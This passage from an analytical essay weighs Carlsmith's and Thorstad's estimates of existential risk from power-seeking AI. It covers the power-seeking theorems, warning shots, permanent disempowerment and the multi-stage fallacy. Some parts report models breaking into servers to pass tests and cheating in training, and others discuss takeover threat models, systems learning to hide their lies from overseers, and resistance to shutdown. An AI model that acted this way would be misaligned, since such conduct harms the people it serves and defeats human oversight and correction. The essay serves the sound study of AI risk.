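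These findings make it hard to rely on moral understanding as a safeguard, but they don't establish catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping. An agent that breaks into a server to pass a test gives too little weight to other people's rules, but we can't infer from this how it would weigh the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad can reasonably say that the extreme misalignment he asked about has not been demonstrated. It is much harder to see how he could be 99.9% confident about Alignment difficulty, as he was in 2021, when training still produces such different results from one model to the next.

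### Counting reward functions

The theorems instead address what we could predict about an agent's behavior if we knew almost nothing about its goals. The best-known result comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021).

Suppose, as a toy case, that an agent can either shut down or keep running, and if it keeps running it can choose among three end states, A, B and C. Only the end state matters to it. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to shutdown, A, B and C. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. This doesn't assume that the agent fears death or likes power, only that three options have more chances than one to include the best.

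Turner and colleagues proved results like this for a general class of models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front scales the result so that a state that gives a reward of 2 at every step forever has a power of 2.

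If the rewards in the toy case are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all 24 arrangements are equally likely, shutdown has a power of 2.5, the average reward. The point from which the agent can choose A, B or C has a power of 3.75, the average value of the highest of the three rewards.

They then proved that if one state's possible futures include a relabeled copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Under some further conditions, moving toward the larger set of futures also tends to be the best choice. From this they conjectured that agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

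Real AI systems don't choose perfectly, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to "retargetable" decision-makers, which are roughly systems that we could redirect toward different outcomes by changing a setting such as the reward function. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that trained systems would seek power for most reward settings, but only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

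### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad first objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. An AI's tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't show that it would try to disempower humanity, though it would help explain why we couldn't turn off an AI that was already trying. Power in Turner's sense also doesn't have to come at our expense. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales will try to put itself in a good position to save them. The conjecture about accumulating resources would help close this gap, but Turner and colleagues offered little argument for it.

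He then replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. In the toy case, if Dreamland has nine states, it contains the best of the 12 outcomes in three quarters of all arrangements. By the reasoning that led us to expect resistance to shutdown, we should now expect most agents to go to Dreamland. If they would, adding Dreamland is an easy fix. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, then counting states is a bad way to predict behavior.

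Thorstad's deepest objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and other possible arrangements of those values don't affect what it does. The 18 arrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them. For example, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the values he places on these acts would favor a crime, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one. His related complaint about "designer neutrality" in the 2024 paper is that the theorems leave out the people who choose the rewards and are trying to avoid bad ones.

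I would be wrong to read the theorems as forecasts, then, and Thorstad is right about that much.

The 24 arrangements of rewards don't give us 24 equally likely AIs. But Thorstad's example of the old lady works because we already know that he had a decent upbringing. Applying it to AI assumes that training instills values about as reliably as an upbringing does, and the cheating results put that in doubt.

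The Dreamland example also doesn't undermine a simpler argument. An agent that keeps running can usually shut itself down or enter Dreamland later, so it gives up very little by waiting, however many states we count.

### Tarsney's partial defense

Christian Tarsney, who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021, built a more general model based on that idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He treats power as the range of lotteries open to an agent, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He assumes the agent maximizes expected utility, and represents our ignorance of its goals by drawing its utility function at random, without favoring any outcome in advance. He then compares four ways option A might give more power than option B.

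| A gives more power than B if | An agent with random goals is |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery B offers, and more | more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | almost certain to choose A |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and more, once we relabel the outcomes | at least as likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | more likely to choose A |

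Survival fits the first row because a dead agent has only one lottery left, and with some idealization a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power nearly fit the second row, since they help with almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal.

But real options are rarely ordered so neatly. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four outcomes, for example, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving the rest at a sixth each.

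An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 5/6 from the boost, so it prefers to rule out the bad outcome. An agent that is happy with only one outcome gets 1/3 from ruling out another outcome and 1/2 from the boost, so it prefers the boost. We can't say which option gives an agent more power, in a sense that predicts its behavior, unless we know something about its goals.

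The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could not expect to do better in any other situation, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney adds that an agent may still decline such power if its prospects are already very good or if getting it would mean sacrificing a great deal. In a world where many agents keep each other in check, we may learn relatively little from the convergence result. Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion through a different argument, which works best for systems that could take over easily.

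Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he thinks it's unclear whether developers will struggle to train out unwanted tendencies. He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone in a group of friends would give way to anyone who asked for a different pizza topping, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

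He would most like to know how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is small and failure would be very bad for it. To calculate that, we'd need well-founded assumptions about the goals that training produces, and he deliberately built his model without any.

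## Incentives, disempowerment and the effect of multiplying

Thorstad has published far less about the rest of Carlsmith's argument than about instrumental convergence. Carlsmith's short summary of the 2021 review doesn't pair Thorstad's objections with particular probabilities, so it takes some guesswork to link Thorstad's questions about strategic awareness to his 20% for Incentives, or his doubts about permanence to his 0.5% for Disempowerment.

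### How much strategic awareness does an APS system need?

Thorstad's 20% for Incentives was the lowest figure any reviewer gave. The next lowest was 50%.

Carlsmith's 80% rests mostly on how useful such systems would be. Running a business or a series of experiments takes planning, and planning well in those settings requires understanding money, institutions and other people. He also thought the available techniques might favor such systems, since the cheapest way to automate many jobs might be to train one general planner that can learn new tasks from little data. Planning and strategic awareness might also appear as by-products in systems trained for something else, such as predicting text. He counts all of this as "incentives": if people will pay for tables and flammable wood is the only material, he says, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as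 happy with fireproof ones.

Building only narrow systems wouldn't necessarily make the premise false. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive with one program that proposes plans, one that predicts earnings, and one that predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. None of them has the goal of making money for the company, but the combination plans toward that goal using an understanding of the world, so it could count as an APS system. Still, Carlsmith is wary of his intuitions here, because people have often claimed that AI would need some human ability to do a task, and he thinks their track record is quite poor.

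The likelihood of the premise depends on how much strategic awareness it requires. Carlsmith sets a fairly low standard, requiring roughly human foresight about things like resisting shutdown. Someone who pictures a system that can scheme for years will find it much less obvious that anyone needs to build one. Thorstad may have had such a system in mind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had a similar worry. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he wrote that strategic awareness might matter most, because long-range planning seemed to him much harder than human-level language ability. But he counted this doubt in his 25% estimate for Timelines and accepted Carlsmith's 80% for Incentives. He expected strong demand for such systems once they were feasible, since explosive economic growth might require AI that replaces human workers rather than just advising them.

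In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness, or both. By late 2026, developers compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so there is clearly demand for agentic planning. These agents can also explain what would happen if they resisted shutdown, because they learned about the world from enormous amounts of human writing. Carlsmith had warned that training on such data was a poor way to limit what a system understands about its situation. It is less clear how often this knowledge shapes the agents' plans. An agent fixing a bug has little reason to think about power over people, although the model that tried to break into AISI's systems was at least planning around access it didn't have.

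Under Carlsmith's broad definition, then, Thorstad's 20% now looks much too low. Thorstad could defend it by narrowing the definition to systems that plan over years to gain and hold power, because wide use of today's agents doesn't show that people want such systems. But the later premises would then be about more dangerous systems, and his 0.5% for Disempowerment would be harder to defend. Carlsmith faces the opposite problem, and he said readers should bear in mind that his definition also includes weaker systems when they set their overall probabilities.

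Thorstad's estimate for Incentives has little effect on his total. If he raised it to 100% and kept his other estimates the same, the total would still be only about one in 900,000.

Thorstad's 75% for Timelines is consistent with his later work against the singularity hypothesis. That hypothesis says that AI systems will improve themselves until, in a short time, they are far more intelligent than humans. APS systems could arrive by 2070 without such rapid self-improvement. Carlsmith doesn't assume it either, though he thinks it would leave people less time to respond to failures. If Thorstad is right about the singularity, that is a reason to assign Disempowerment a lower probability.

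### Could people correct the failures?

Carlsmith expected warning shots, in which people catch fairly weak systems lying, breaking out of their test environments or taking resources without permission. He gave three reasons why these might not be enough.

Developers may notice a problem and still fail to fix it. If they penalize a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at judging which attempts to gain power would fail, so warning signs could become rarer even if the systems are no safer. Some developers may continue despite the warnings, for profit or because a rival is catching up. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

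He also thought people would find useful systems hard to give up. Suppose scientists bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, who would design vaccines or win elections for us in return for food and entertainment. Many people would want to use them even if they knew the chimps might seize power given the chance, and anyone who refused would start losing to competitors who used them.

Still, Carlsmith didn't think failure was inevitable. An AI system seeking power might need factories, laboratories or large amounts of computing power, which are hard to hide. People have also held back from some technologies, such as human cloning, and nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power.

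Aschenbrenner was more hopeful. He told Open Philanthropy that the world already contains powerful agents with bad goals, such as China and Amazon, and that competition keeps them in check. He argued that a misaligned AI would likewise face other AI systems, including ones built for cyber defense, and that governments could cut off its computing power, if necessary by having the US Navy stop chip shipments or by firing missiles at data centers. He also thought that societies were, if anything, too cautious about new technology. Regulators had paused a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and no country had run human challenge trials in 2020, even though getting a vaccine earlier would have been a huge competitive advantage.

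Carlsmith replied that AI systems could keep each other in check without keeping humans in power, much as chimpanzees have very little say in the world even though no single human rules it. He imagined several evenly matched systems, each trying to maximize clicks on a different website and each far more powerful than any human institution. He also doubted that their failures would be independent, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Training a system also takes much more computing power than running one, so a trained system might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's supply.

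I think Carlsmith has the stronger argument on only one point in this exchange, that rivalry among AI systems isn't enough. Aschenbrenner may well be right that people could get useful help from AI systems they don't fully trust, which is a separate matter. Carlsmith himself expected complicated bargaining between humans and AI systems if progress was gradual, and found that somewhat comforting.

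Nate Soares thought correction would almost certainly fail. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. AI might pass through that range in a weekend, so he thought we would probably never get a warning on that scale. If we did, he expected us to waste it, as he thought we were wasting the warning from Covid. The pandemic had cost ten trillion dollars but hadn't led to a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous). Daniel Kokotajlo was also pessimistic about how well civilization would respond.

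Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling, and the point about the narrow range made him consider revising his figure for Disempowerment. But he thought an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a bioweapon would provoke research bans and perhaps threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares granted that this might be enough, but thought such a partial disaster very unlikely.

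The next table puts these views into numbers. The last column is the chance, given the first three premises, that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage and then permanently disempower humanity. Soares made up his rough figures on the spot.

| Reviewer | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% |
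| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Soares | 95% | 95% | 90% |

The software engineer is the most useful comparison for Thorstad. The engineer was even more optimistic than Thorstad about avoiding high-impact failures, expecting warning shots and feedback to prevent them, but gave Disempowerment a 90% probability if such failures happened anyway. This makes sense if we expect early warnings to be our main protection, since they would already have failed by that stage. Thorstad needs some other protection that would still work in 199 cases out of 200.

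### What "permanent" rules out

Thorstad's stated doubt was about whether the disempowerment would be permanent, and the premise is demanding. Humanity must lose power more or less everywhere and never get it back. A terrible decade that people recover from wouldn't count, and neither would a lasting stalemate in which AI systems held some territory or industries.

The philosopher Adam Bales has pointed out that AI systems can gain power without humans losing it. If AI systems doubled the world economy and controlled everything they added, people would still own as much as before. But people would be in a weaker position in a conflict, because their share of the economy would have fallen to half.

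Carlsmith also considered power-sharing. For example, people might decide to live with a misaligned system if they could remove it only by shutting down the internet. He thought that things would already be dire by then, and that a system with long-term goals would keep trying to get more power. Such an arrangement might or might not last. To justify 0.5%, we'd need good reasons to think that nearly every disaster of this kind would end in a recovery or a stable bargain, and a general doubt about permanence isn't enough.

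Carlsmith and Thorstad both think that permanently losing power against our will would almost certainly destroy humanity's long-term potential. Aschenbrenner put the probability at only 50%, partly because he thought AI systems might have better values than ours.

### Does multiplying make the total too small?

Several reviewers thought that Carlsmith's method pushes estimates down, which Soares called the multi-stage fallacy. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step about 50%. Three such steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%, even if nothing about the world has changed. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it depended more on the number of steps than on the evidence.

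Breaking a claim into steps is harmless if each probability takes the earlier steps as given, but this is hard to do. If the first few steps of a surprising story come true, the person who told it probably understood the situation, and we should be much more confident in the rest. Soares thought people rarely raise their later probabilities enough. He noticed the effect in his own estimate, which was 77% with three steps and about 69% with six.

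A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises were false. For instance, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith acknowledged this and said that his total was, strictly, a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070.

Eli Lifland objected that people who go through Carlsmith's premises tend to picture one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it will disempower us. He would rather ask how likely we are to reach a situation in which nobody deploys a system that could disempower us. The difference matters when there are many developers. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one of them would is 64%.

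Soares showed how the same method could make survival look unlikely. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, and we give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, our chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that we might survive without meeting all three conditions. He also argued that some claims do have many parts and should get a low probability. For example, the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should be tiny, and it would be a mistake to raise it just because the claim has many parts.

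Carlsmith tested his estimate by cutting the argument to three premises and assigning them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product was again about 5%. This isn't a very strong test, since he already knew the longer version's result.

Ben Garfinkel's numbers are better evidence that the effect is real. His answers multiplied out to 0.4%, but he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He said he was sympathetic to the idea that the many steps had biased the total downward, even if the argument needs them. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to it too.

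The estimates of the 21 superforecasters who reviewed the report in 2023 show a similar gap. The table lists their combined figure for each premise and its ratio to Thorstad's.

| Premise | Superforecasters | Compared with Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 1.1 times |
| Incentives | 90% | 4.5 times |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 580 times |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 0.8 times |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 10 times |
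| Catastrophe | 40% | 0.4 times |

These figures multiply to about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' combined estimate for all six premises was 1%. Part of the gap may come from how Good Judgment combined the answers, because the typical total needn't equal the product of the typical answers. In separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe, though over a much longer period.

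This suggests that multiplying can make an estimate several times too low. That can't explain Thorstad's 0.00002%, which is far lower than anyone would get by merely trying to look uncertain at every step. If we replace his figures for Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment with 50% each and keep the other four, his total is about 1.1%, which is 50,000 times higher.

But Soares's point about later steps does apply to Thorstad. Suppose half of his 0.1% for Alignment difficulty comes from the possibility that the pessimists are broadly right, in which case Disempowerment would have a 50% chance. If alignment turns out to be difficult, there is then an even chance that the pessimists are right, so Disempowerment should get at least 25%. A trillion dollars of damage would presumably strengthen their case further. For 0.5% to be the correct figure for Disempowerment, at most a hundredth of the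 0.1% can come from that possibility, so Thorstad would have to give it a chance of at most one in 100,000.

### How sure could anyone be?

A very small probability estimate is also sensitive to the chance that the person who made it reasoned badly. Suppose Thorstad thought there was a 1% chance that Carlsmith had judged the evidence correctly in estimating the risk at 5%. Thorstad's own estimate would then be at least 1% of 5%, or 0.05%, even if he treated the risk as zero in the other 99% of cases. That is more than 2,000 times his published figure. To keep this possibility from doubling that figure, he would have to put the chance that Carlsmith is right below about one in 230,000.

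Kokotajlo made an argument of this general kind in his review, from what Carlsmith's summary calls "minimal deference to pessimists".

The best reply on Thorstad's behalf is that we can't defer like this to everyone. People have predicted the end of the world in countless ways. If we gave 1% credence to each of a hundred prophets, each predicting a 5% chance of a different doomsday, we'd reach a total risk of about 5% without any evidence. Very low numbers are normal for detailed, speculative claims that nobody has supported well, and Thorstad thinks the case for AI catastrophe is one of these. Carlsmith shared some of this doubt. His argument struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he expected such visions of the future to be wrong in general. He also noted that most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI. He had tried to allow for both concerns in his 5%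 estimate.

This reply justifies starting from a low number, perhaps a very low one, but not ignoring what other careful people conclude after studying the argument. The superforecasters weren't chosen for being worried about AI, and they were more optimistic than Thorstad about High-impact failures and Catastrophe, but their 1% is still about 45,000 times his total. Carlsmith said their reviews had moved him only somewhat, partly because nobody knows how good superforecasters are at questions about the distant future. Thorstad could discount their forecasts for the same reason. But if people with excellent records can't be trusted much on such questions, it is hard to see how one reviewer could be confident enough to put the risk at one in 4.5 million.
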